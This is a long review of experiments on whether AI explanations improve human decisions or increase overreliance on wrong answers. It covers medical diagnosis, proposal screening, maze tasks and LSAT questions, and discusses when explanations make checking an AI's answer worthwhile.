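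A confusing trace may sometimes be more useful than a clear one. When people in the experiment by Palod and colleagues rated a trace as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated a trace as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers with traces rated unhelpful were wrong, so people's frustration was a good warning sign. People rated one-sided explanations highest, calling them helpful in 83% of responses, although another model had written these explanations after the fact and they did not show how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answers.

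### Why explanations make people more accepting

One possible cause is that people mistake uninformative parts of an explanation for evidence. In half of the groups in the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues also showed two separate assessments of the price, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. They had chosen the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, but a buyer might reasonably assume that the advice was more reliable when they did.

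Showing people the separate assessments made them accept right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but overrule wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). Both changes were significant. People followed the advice more often when they saw the assessments agree, even though agreement in this experiment was no sign that the advice was right. Seeing the assessments disagree made no difference. In a real system, agreement might be a good sign, and people would then be right to treat it as one.

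Explanations might also make people feel less responsible for the decision. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP scores for the car's features. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and participants weren't told how well they were doing.

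Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who had seen SHAP scores rated it as more transparent. People who found it transparent also tended to trust its competence and hold it responsible, and people with either of those views more often abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But among people with similar trust and responsibility ratings, those who found the AI more transparent made this mistake less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people spot the AI's mistakes but also makes them defer to it.

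This is a plausible account, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The researchers chose at random who saw SHAP scores, but they did not randomize trust or the sense of responsibility. Someone who had followed the AI's advice might say afterwards that the AI was responsible, in which case the switching would have caused the rating. Comparing the two groups also gives little sign of harm. The correlation between seeing SHAP scores and making bad switches was 0.105, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people. For good switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, it was 0.039.

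On average, participants switched for the worse about once and for the better 0.6 times. The AI was wrong half the time, so unsurprisingly, consulting this AI did slightly more harm than good.

### How large the effect is

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 27 articles. These covered feature attributions, similar examples, and explanations of what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. People who saw explanations were 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). They were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than people who had no AI, so most of the benefit came from the AI's answers.

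In the used-car experiment, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. On that scale, the pooled effect of explanations would be about one percentage point, with a confidence interval from almost zero to just under two.

Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and a statistically non-significant 0.05 in low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled estimate fell to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15). The type of explanation made no significant difference.

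Large effects in opposite directions can also average out to nearly zero. In an experiment by Cau and Spano (2025), explanations of wrong answers that the AI gave with low confidence reduced overreliance among people who do not particularly enjoy thinking hard, but increased it among people who do. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a few experiments in which explanations did lead people to rely on the AI appropriately, so that the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

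The meta-analysis pools overall accuracy, so it cannot show whether people catch more mistakes. The experiments that report right and wrong answers separately give a rough idea. With explanations that argued only for the AI's answer, acceptance rose by 11 points for right answers and five for wrong ones on the factual questions, by five and two points on the used cars, and by 14 and five points on the entrance exam problems. People may have become slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones while also accepting more wrong ones. But none of the three experiments establishes that improvement, and the results from Marusich and colleagues suggest the opposite.

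Experiments of this size are poorly suited to settling the question, because only some of the answers people see are wrong. If people accept about half of an AI's wrong answers, researchers need around 1,570 judgements of wrong answers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change. Mishra and colleagues had about 480 in each group, and Palod and colleagues had about 100. The used-car results are compatible with explanations making people miss noticeably more of the AI's mistakes or helping them catch a few more.

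## What happens when professionals and patients read AI explanations

Experts should be harder to mislead than laypeople. In the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, wrong explanations mainly harmed people who knew little about birds. But professionals also have to judge cases outside their specialty, and some explanations contain claims that nobody can check.

An early test with hospital staff had discouraging results. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions the clinicians saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations.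 For the biased models, these highlighted parts of the chest X-ray unrelated to the disease, which could have warned the clinicians that something was wrong with the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from the normal models raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with heat maps. Predictions from the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps recovered about two points of that loss, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even at the favourable end of the margin of error, they would have recovered only about seven of the 11.3 points.

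### Laypeople judging photographs of moles

Readers have to work out for themselves why the coloured area of a heat map matters, whereas a narrative explanation includes the reason. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared the two kinds of explanation among members of the public and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

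In the first experiment, 623 laypeople each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Half of the photographs showed dark skin. Participants also saw an image classifier's answers, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on ten and wrong on two for everyone. Some participants saw only the answer and a confidence percentage. Others saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a narrative explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V wrote its reasons after the classifier had chosen the diagnosis, so they could not show how the classifier had reached it.

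Among people who judged each photograph alone before seeing the AI's answer, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of support added or took away.

| Support | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence percentage | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
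| Narrative explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Narrative explanations helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong. They came out ahead overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. With a less accurate AI, the balance would change. If the AI is right with probability p, and people respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, the advantage of a narrative explanation over the bare answer is:

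advantage in points = p × (13.4 − 8.6) − (1 − p) × (21.1 − 14.6) = 4.8p − 6.5(1 − p)

This is zero when p = 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%. Narrative explanations give higher accuracy than bare answers when the AI is right more often than that, and lower accuracy when it is right less often.

By the same figures, laypeople would do better without the AI unless it is right more than about 63% of the time with bare answers (14.6 ÷ 23.2) or 61% with narrative explanations (21.1 ÷ 34.5). Both thresholds are above 58%, the point at which the two formats are equally accurate. So wherever this AI would have helped laypeople at all, narrative explanations would have made them more accurate on average than bare answers.

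That average treats all mistakes as equally bad. Out of 1,200 photographs in the experiment, the AI would be right about 1,000 and wrong about 200. Compared with bare answers, narrative explanations would lead to 48 more correct decisions on the 1,000 and 13 fewer on the 200. If the 48 were all avoided false alarms and the 13 were all missed melanomas, bare answers would be better for anyone who considers a missed melanoma more than 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Most patients surely would. The real mix of mistakes was probably less lopsided, but most of the improvement with AI did come from harmless moles. Accuracy on those rose by about 11 points, which implies a rise of only about one point on melanomas.

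The break-even point is also uncertain. Each participant saw only two wrong answers, and the differences in overall accuracy between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant. The extra harm from narrative explanations of wrong answers was only just significant (p = 0.035). People would probably also follow an AI less if they noticed it was often wrong, which would shift the break-even point.

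Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and for how much it could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right, narrative explanations had the clearest advantage over heat maps and similar photographs among the explanations the dermatologists had rated poorly. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

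The narratives for wrong answers usually applied a real diagnostic criterion to an ambiguous feature in the photograph, and rarely described one that wasn't there. In one case, the classifier misclassified an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's narrative supported this by noting that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and the mole was somewhat asymmetrical. A layperson who checked the photograph would have seen the asymmetry without knowing that benign moles can also be asymmetrical.

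When the AI was wrong, narrative explanations also weakened the link between participants' confidence and their accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes how a patient could arrive at a clinic convinced of the AI's wrong diagnosis, leaving the doctor to talk them out of it as well as find the right one.

But the participants were not patients. They looked at photographs of other people's skin and had no medical history to consider. They also had to choose between two diagnoses, whereas someone with a worrying mole mainly has to decide whether to see a doctor. Mistaking a harmless mole for melanoma might send that person to a clinic unnecessarily, and missing a melanoma might keep them from going.

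### Primary care physicians and medical students

In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave a much harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had six years of practice on average. The physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, and entered up to three possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

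The physicians' first choice was right in 11.5% of cases without AI, and this rose by 21.5 points with AI. Bare answers helped them most (+25.8 points) and narrative explanations least (+17.7 points), the opposite of the ranking among laypeople. The difference between bare answers and narrative explanations was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with narratives to four points better.

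Wrong answers from the AI hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training and resisted the AI's mistakes, and they call medical expertise a "cognitive firewall". The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because physicians who were right 11.5% of the time could lose at most 11.5 points, whereas the laypeople could have lost far more.

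A physician can also overrely on the AI without any change in accuracy, by switching from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose a physician first types "psoriasis" for a patient with Lyme disease, then switches to "ringworm" because the AI suggests it. Their accuracy is zero both before and after. Many switches leave accuracy unchanged when there are hundreds of possible diagnoses, whereas every switch changed it in the mole experiment, which had only two possible answers.

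The physicians also resisted the AI when it was right. With AI help, their first choice was right in about a third of cases, although copying the AI every time would have been right in about 79%. The right diagnosis was among their three choices in about 60% of cases, up from 16% without AI, so many seem to have added the AI's suggestion below their own. This may be a sensible way to use a second opinion, but it shows general caution about the AI rather than skill at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

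To separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. They classed participants as deferential if their only correct answers were on photographs the AI also got right. The share of deferential participants was significantly higher among students than among physicians, by about seven percentage points. This comparison is more informative than the one between physicians and laypeople because students and physicians saw the same diseases.

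But this definition of deference also includes people who are bad at the task. Someone who ignored the AI and named the right disease 11.5% of the time would get two given photographs wrong in 78% of cases, and could then count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople had been less accurate before they saw the AI's answers (65.8% against 72.5%). Part of that correlation comes from how the researchers defined deference, though people who know less may plausibly also defer more, as the unsure medical students in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues did.

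Narrative explanations did have one clear advantage for physicians. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.08. With narrative explanations the correlation was 0.49, a significant improvement, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. Doctors who can tell which of their diagnoses are doubtful know when to order a test or ask a specialist. The result needs to be replicated, because its reported significance level implies a group of only about 26 physicians.

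### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Explanations looked more useful in an experiment with specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist read a short description of 20 real cases, with one or two CT or MRI scans per case, and typed each diagnosis in their own words.

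One group worked without AI. The others saw text GPT-4 had written in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. The two right-hand columns of the table show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Most entries are ranges because the rate depended on whether GPT-4's reasons were correct.

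| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step explanations improved accuracy significantly compared with no AI. Accuracy with them was also 7.2 points higher than with the short answers (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points higher than with the lists (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being better able to judge GPT-4's answer when they could follow its reasoning.

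The last column supports this explanation for the lists but not for the short answers. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who saw short answers, but they followed more of the right ones. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained a mistake, they followed it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound (90.8%). There is no sign in these figures that they used flaws in the reasoning to decide what to accept, though they may have recognised the diagnosis as right regardless of the reasoning.

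Part of the advantage came from better diagnoses. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 could account for up to five of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, and radiologists still did significantly better with step-by-step explanations than with short answers. Second, they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, apparently eight cases, judging by the reported percentages. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with lists and 89.6% with short answers, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. The second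 check compares the formats on cases where they were equally accurate, but it discards most of the cases, including those in which the format might have mattered most.

The short answers averaged 63 words and often included a brief rationale, so the experiment mainly compared short explanations with long ones rather than explanations with answers alone. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so, as in the hotel review experiment, people could have improved just by accepting more of its answers.

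Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses at the top of a list surprisingly often, given that doctors learn to compare several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues point to older research on how people judge whether a list of possible causes is complete. A list of five can look complete, so the reader stops thinking of alternatives. Listing other possibilities therefore doesn't guarantee that an expert will doubt the first.

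### Why the two medical studies differ

The physicians in the skin study did slightly worse with narrative explanations than with answers alone, and the radiologists did better with long explanations than with short ones. These results may not conflict. The confidence interval is −21 to +4 points for the physicians and 0.3 to 14 points for the radiologists, so a real benefit of two or three points would fit both. But the studies also differed in ways that could have produced different effects.

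The radiologists were working in their own field, and those without AI were right 77.6% of the time on the eight cases in the second check. A radiologist who reads that a pattern of liver masses suggests metastatic cancer knows what else could cause it. The primary care physicians rarely recognised the diseases in the photographs, so they had less knowledge to check claims against.

The radiologists also had more information to check the explanations against. Each case described the patient's symptoms and often what other scans had shown. A step such as "the patient had been blind in that eye for years, which suggests a long-standing problem" draws on this information. In the skin study, the participants had only a photograph, with no age, history or examination, and the explanations mostly described what it was supposed to show.

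Xu and colleagues showed the same diagnosis with every kind of explanation, so the differences between their groups reflect the explanations alone. In the radiology experiment, the diagnosis and the explanation changed together, which makes the explanation's effect harder to isolate. But that design is closer to how a hospital would use a language model, since a prompt that asks for reasoning affects both.

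### Whether the user or the AI goes first

In the skin study results described so far, the physicians made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The radiologists gave only one diagnosis per case, with GPT-4's text already in front of them. Xu and colleagues tested whether this order matters by showing some laypeople and physicians the AI's answer from the start. These participants then saw each photograph again without the AI's answer and could change their minds.

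Both orders produced about the same final accuracy. The difference was half a point among laypeople and two points among physicians, and neither was significant. Seeing the AI first did seem to make people more deferential. The share of deferential laypeople was 8.4 points higher on average, though this was not significant after adjusting for other differences between participants. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who saw narrative explanations. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of order and explanation, so that increase amounts to only a few people.

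Xu and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which early information biases later judgements towards it, and they recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A physician who reads "Lyme disease" and a paragraph of reasons before looking closely at a rash may search it for signs of Lyme disease, whereas one who has already entered "ringworm" has considered at least one other diagnosis.

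There is also an argument for showing the AI's answer early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Both findings make sense if early suggestions have more influence. The better order would then depend on how accurate the AI is and how much harm its mistakes do.

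### Screening proposals for a health competition

Unlike doctors, who can eventually find out whether a diagnosis was right, many professionals make judgements that may never have a definite answer, such as whether an idea deserves funding. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied such judgements in a real competition. MIT Solve, a platform that supports social enterprises, had invited proposals for improving access to health care. The experiment used 48 of these proposals, and 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal should advance to the next round.

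Some evaluators worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, and others saw the same recommendation with a written rationale. Those who saw the recommendation, with or without the rationale, agreed with GPT-4 more often than those working alone, particularly when it recommended rejection.

The researchers have described the results differently over time. An earlier paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, focused on how often people followed GPT-4. Evaluators with AI were nine percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. Seeing a rationale made no difference to how often they followed GPT-4 when it recommended rejection on objective grounds, which they could verify. When the grounds were subjective, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale.

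In the 2025 conference version, Lane and colleagues reported that people made better decisions with either kind of AI support than alone, and that rationales increased agreement but not decision quality. They presented the rejection of promising, unconventional proposals as a possible concern. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the researchers conclude in the 2026 version that only bare recommendations improved decisions, and that rationales substantially increased wrongful rejections. In all the versions that assess quality, rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations, but the results differ on whether people with rationales still did better than people without AI.

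A wrongful rejection here means that an evaluator turned down a proposal that a panel of experts would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of the 2026 version, reports that the panel had four members and that the rationales reduced the opposite mistake, advancing proposals that the panel would have rejected. This looks like what signal detection theory calls a shift in the criterion. Evaluators became more willing to reject proposals, without clearly becoming better at telling good ones from bad ones.

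Such a shift can do harm even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose rationales cause evaluators to reject five more weak proposals and five more strong ones. They make the same number of mistakes as before, but reviewers in the next round would probably have rejected the weak proposals anyway, and nobody will look at the strong ones again. In fraud detection, where missing a bad case may cost more than investigating a good one, the same shift could be an improvement.

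The panel's verdict is only a stand-in for a proposal's quality. Four experts can all undervalue an unusual idea, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded. Some of the "wrongful" rejections may therefore have been reasonable disagreements with the panel.

According to the researchers, as quoted by Wright, the rationales work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an experiment with software for planning nurses' shifts, offers some direct evidence that explanations can draw attention away from what users need to check. Eye tracking showed that participants who saw explanations looked more at them and less at the shift plan they needed to judge. Even so, they did not accept significantly more of the AI's advice or become significantly more confident. Some participants said that explanations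 made them more willing to act on the advice, but their behaviour did not reflect this.

### Expertise in the subject and expertise in AI

In the screening experiment, the recommendations and rationales affected the 72 experts and 156 community volunteers similarly. However, *The Narrative AI Advantage* defined experts as people connected to MIT Solve, such as employees, sponsors or reviewers. They knew the competition, but did not necessarily know more about health care than the volunteers did.

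The type of claim probably mattered as well. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows enlarged lymph nodes can look for them, but even an experienced evaluator has nothing comparable to check when a rationale says that a proposal "lacks a compelling path to scale." Consistent with this, the rationales increased agreement only on matters of opinion.

Knowing how AI works does not seem to reliably substitute for knowing the subject. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) describes an experiment by researchers at Cornell University, IBM and the Georgia Institute of Technology. The researchers showed 96 students on computing and AI courses and 53 online workers videos of robots fetching food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots behaved identically, but one gave reasons for its moves in plain English, another only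 announced its moves, and a third displayed numbers describing its current state.

Both groups placed unwarranted faith in the numbers. The online workers took the numbers as a sign of intelligence even when they could not understand them. The students assumed the numbers would help diagnose the robot's behaviour, even when the meaning was unclear. Their training gave them a more sophisticated reason to trust the robot, but their trust was no better founded. The participants rated robots in a video and did not make decisions with them, so the experiment does not show whether students of AI also accept more wrong answers.

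Lane and colleagues suggest that practice working with AI could help where subject knowledge does not. Their evidence is that evaluators who clicked more while considering a GPT-4 rejection on objective grounds overruled it more often, especially when they had a rationale to read. But clicking measures attention rather than experience with AI, and evaluators who already doubted a rejection may have clicked more because they were looking for reasons to overrule it.

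## When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Overreliance on AI may often be a choice about effort. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI system which tax category an invoice belongs in. Looking it up in the tax rules would take five minutes, and the system is usually right. If she accepts a wrong answer, she may have decided, perhaps without noticing, that the check was not worth five minutes.

As a simplification, checking an answer pays when

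q · d · L > c

Here q is the user's perceived chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that checking reveals the mistake, L is the loss from an undetected mistake, and c is the cost of checking. A user who accepts the answer unchecked expects to lose q·L. A user who checks incurs c and still loses L if the AI is wrong and the check misses it, for an expected total of c + q(1 − d)L. Checking therefore has the lower expected total when q·d·L is greater than c. This rule assumes that correcting a detected mistake adds no cost and that checking never leads anyone to reject a right answer.

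Suppose the bookkeeper thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check catches half of the AI's mistakes, and an undetected mistake takes an hour to fix. A check then saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, slightly more than the five minutes it takes. An explanation could change this balance in several ways.

| Shown with the answer | q | d | Cost of checking | Average saving | Does checking pay? |
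|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 50% | 5 min | 6 min | Barely |
| The relevant tax rule, with a link | 20% | 90% | 2 min | 10.8 min | Yes |
| A confident paragraph without sources | 10% | 50% | 5 min | 3 min | No |
| Forty feature scores to read first | 20% | 50% | 8 min | 6 min | No |

If the AI is actually wrong in 20 cases out of 100, the bookkeeper catches 10 mistakes without an explanation, 18 with the tax rule, and none with the confident paragraph or the scores. The confident paragraph lowers q, so she skips the check even though the answer is as likely to be wrong as before. With the scores, she skips it because they raise c, as time pressure also does.

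An explanation can also raise q where it should be high. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which telling people where an AI tends to fail helped them catch its errors in three fields.

Under this rule, only the user's own loss counts. A loan officer who wrongly turns someone down may lose very little, while the applicant loses a house. The officer can therefore skip a check that would be well worth making if the applicant's loss counted too.

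### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a similar trade-off between accepting an AI's answer and solving the task alone. In their model, a rational person accepts the answer when

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs 4 pence, and the person would pay 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving the task. The last term is then 1 ÷ 10, or ten percentage points. Someone who would be right 84% of the time alone should still accept the answers of an AI that is right 75% of the time. This person knows exactly how accurate the AI is and reasons perfectly, but makes more mistakes than they would alone.

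Holstein and colleagues tested whether pay could correct this by asking 180 people to classify 30 distorted photographs with help from an AI. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence more if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus for solving images on which the AI was unsure.

The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved performance. The bonus that applied to every image led people to pursue the extra money and make worse decisions. The experiment supports the idea that people respond to how much effort a task takes, but it did not test explanations.

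### Five experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people that varied the effort of checking an explanation and the reward for doing so. Participants had to find which of four possible exits from a maze they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time.

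Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route carefully could find the mistake.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Highlighted routes made no clear difference to overreliance in easy mazes (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25), but reduced it in hard ones (50 by 50). Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too. People can solve an easy maze almost as quickly as they can check a route through it, so the explanation saves them little work. In a hard maze, following a highlightedline is much quicker than searching for the exit.

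In the second experiment, the explanation gave the same route in words ("left, left, up, right"). People accepted more wrong answers with these directions than with highlights, and about as many as with no explanation. The directions contained everything needed to check the answer, but following them square by square was tedious.

The third experiment made mistakes very easy to see by turning the line blue where it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong answers each, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be several per cent. Software that can detect an illegal route could also reject the answer itself, without a person having to notice the blue line. The result shows that people reject answers they can see are wrong, but few real explanations could expose a mistake so plainly.

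In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes, some for a bonus of $0.01 each and others for $0.50 each. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger, as the rule predicts when L rises. Highlighted routes reduced overreliance here too.

The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. After each choice, the offer for the maze with an explanation went up or down, until it settled near the point where the participant had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (roughly two cents) for highlights than for written directions.

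These experiments are the best evidence for the effort account, because the researchers directly changed how much effort checking took and what participants gained from it. However, participants had little to lose, and some enjoyed the mazes. The explanations were also ideal for checking, because a route either reaches the exit without crossing a wall or it doesn't.

### Explanations that prove the answer

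Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. It compares mazes to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Finding a way to colour a large network with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour can take an extremely long time, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

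If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and shows a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia that says so, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. Most AI explanations do not make this possible. If an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the words "special effects wowed me", the reader still has to find out whether the critic went on to call the film terrible. Some answers cannot be checked at all when they are given, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime next year.

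Feature attributions and heat maps can reveal a serious flaw, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. Wrong answers often come with plausible explanations, which don't alert the user to the error. And when an explanation is bad, the answer may still be right, so the user either rejects a correct answer or has to solve the problem from scratch.

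By this argument, an explanation's faithfulness matters less for a single decision than whether the reader can check it. For example, if a language model guesses the solution to an equation and then writes a valid proof, the proof is unfaithful to how the model found the solution but still shows that it is right. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may, over time, help people learn what a system does well.

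Explanations that people can check could make even an inaccurate AI useful. Suppose an AI names the right category for only 10% of images, but its explanations let people recognise every right answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time without the AI would be right 10% + 90% × 80% = 82% of the time with it.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld reviewed 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations enabled verification in five of the tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair outperformed both in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did just as well without the explanations.

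This pattern is less conclusive than it looks because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. The maze experiments are a better test, and they support the more limited claim that an explanation must make checking easy enough to be worthwhile, since written directions made verification possible but did not reduce overreliance. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree that depends partly on presentation.

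*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) provides some independent support. In its study of people who answered questions with AI help, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

Fok and Weld also object to treating every accepted AI mistake as a failure. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld would rather judge people by whether they followed whichever of the two was more likely to be right. By that standard, some of what experiments count as overreliance is good judgement that happened to lead to a wrong answer.

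### Hard to work out or hard to decide

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, which looks like the opposite of the maze result.

Zhang and colleagues asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI gave its answer first and was right for 14 of 19 biographies. About half of the participants also saw LIME highlights on the words that counted most for and against that answer. The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI help, so a decision was easy if nearly everyone chose the same profession.

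The coefficients of the study's statistical model imply that, for the easiest biographies, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.4 times as high without highlights as with them. This advantage of highlights disappears for biographies for which about 60% of unaided people choose the same profession. For the hardest biographies, people accepted slightly more wrong answers with highlights than without.

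This change with difficulty was statistically significant for how often people accepted wrong answers (p = 0.039), but not for how often they chose the right profession instead (p = 0.118). The AI's wrong answers misled people at every level of difficulty, with or without highlights. The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that difficulty matters, and it covered only one task and one kind of explanation.

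The two studies can both be right because their tasks are difficult in different ways. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one clear answer, which a highlighted route makes quick to check. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it plausibly fits more than one profession. If the AI calls someone a surgeon and highlights "hospital" and "patients", the reader is no more likely to notice a mistake, because those words fit a physician equally well. In terms of the rule, a highlighted route lowers c, but highlighted words do little to raise d when the reader does not know the answer.

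Zhang and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind suit large volumes of easy decisions, such as clear cases in content moderation. For hard decisions, they suggest giving people information about the subject, such as relevant medical literature alongside a proposed treatment.

### Reasons for and against each option

Explanations helped with hard verbal questions in the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues. The researchers divided 80 students into four equal groups and gave everyone ten questions, six of which ChatGPT-5 answered correctly.

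| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation based on a test preparation book | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Participants who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than any other group. They were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, so they did more than accept its answers. But they still corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers.

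The prompt may explain much of the benefit. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to describe each of the four options in one or two sentences, relate it to the question, and give its confidence in it. The explanations from the book, taken from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, were short arguments for a single option.

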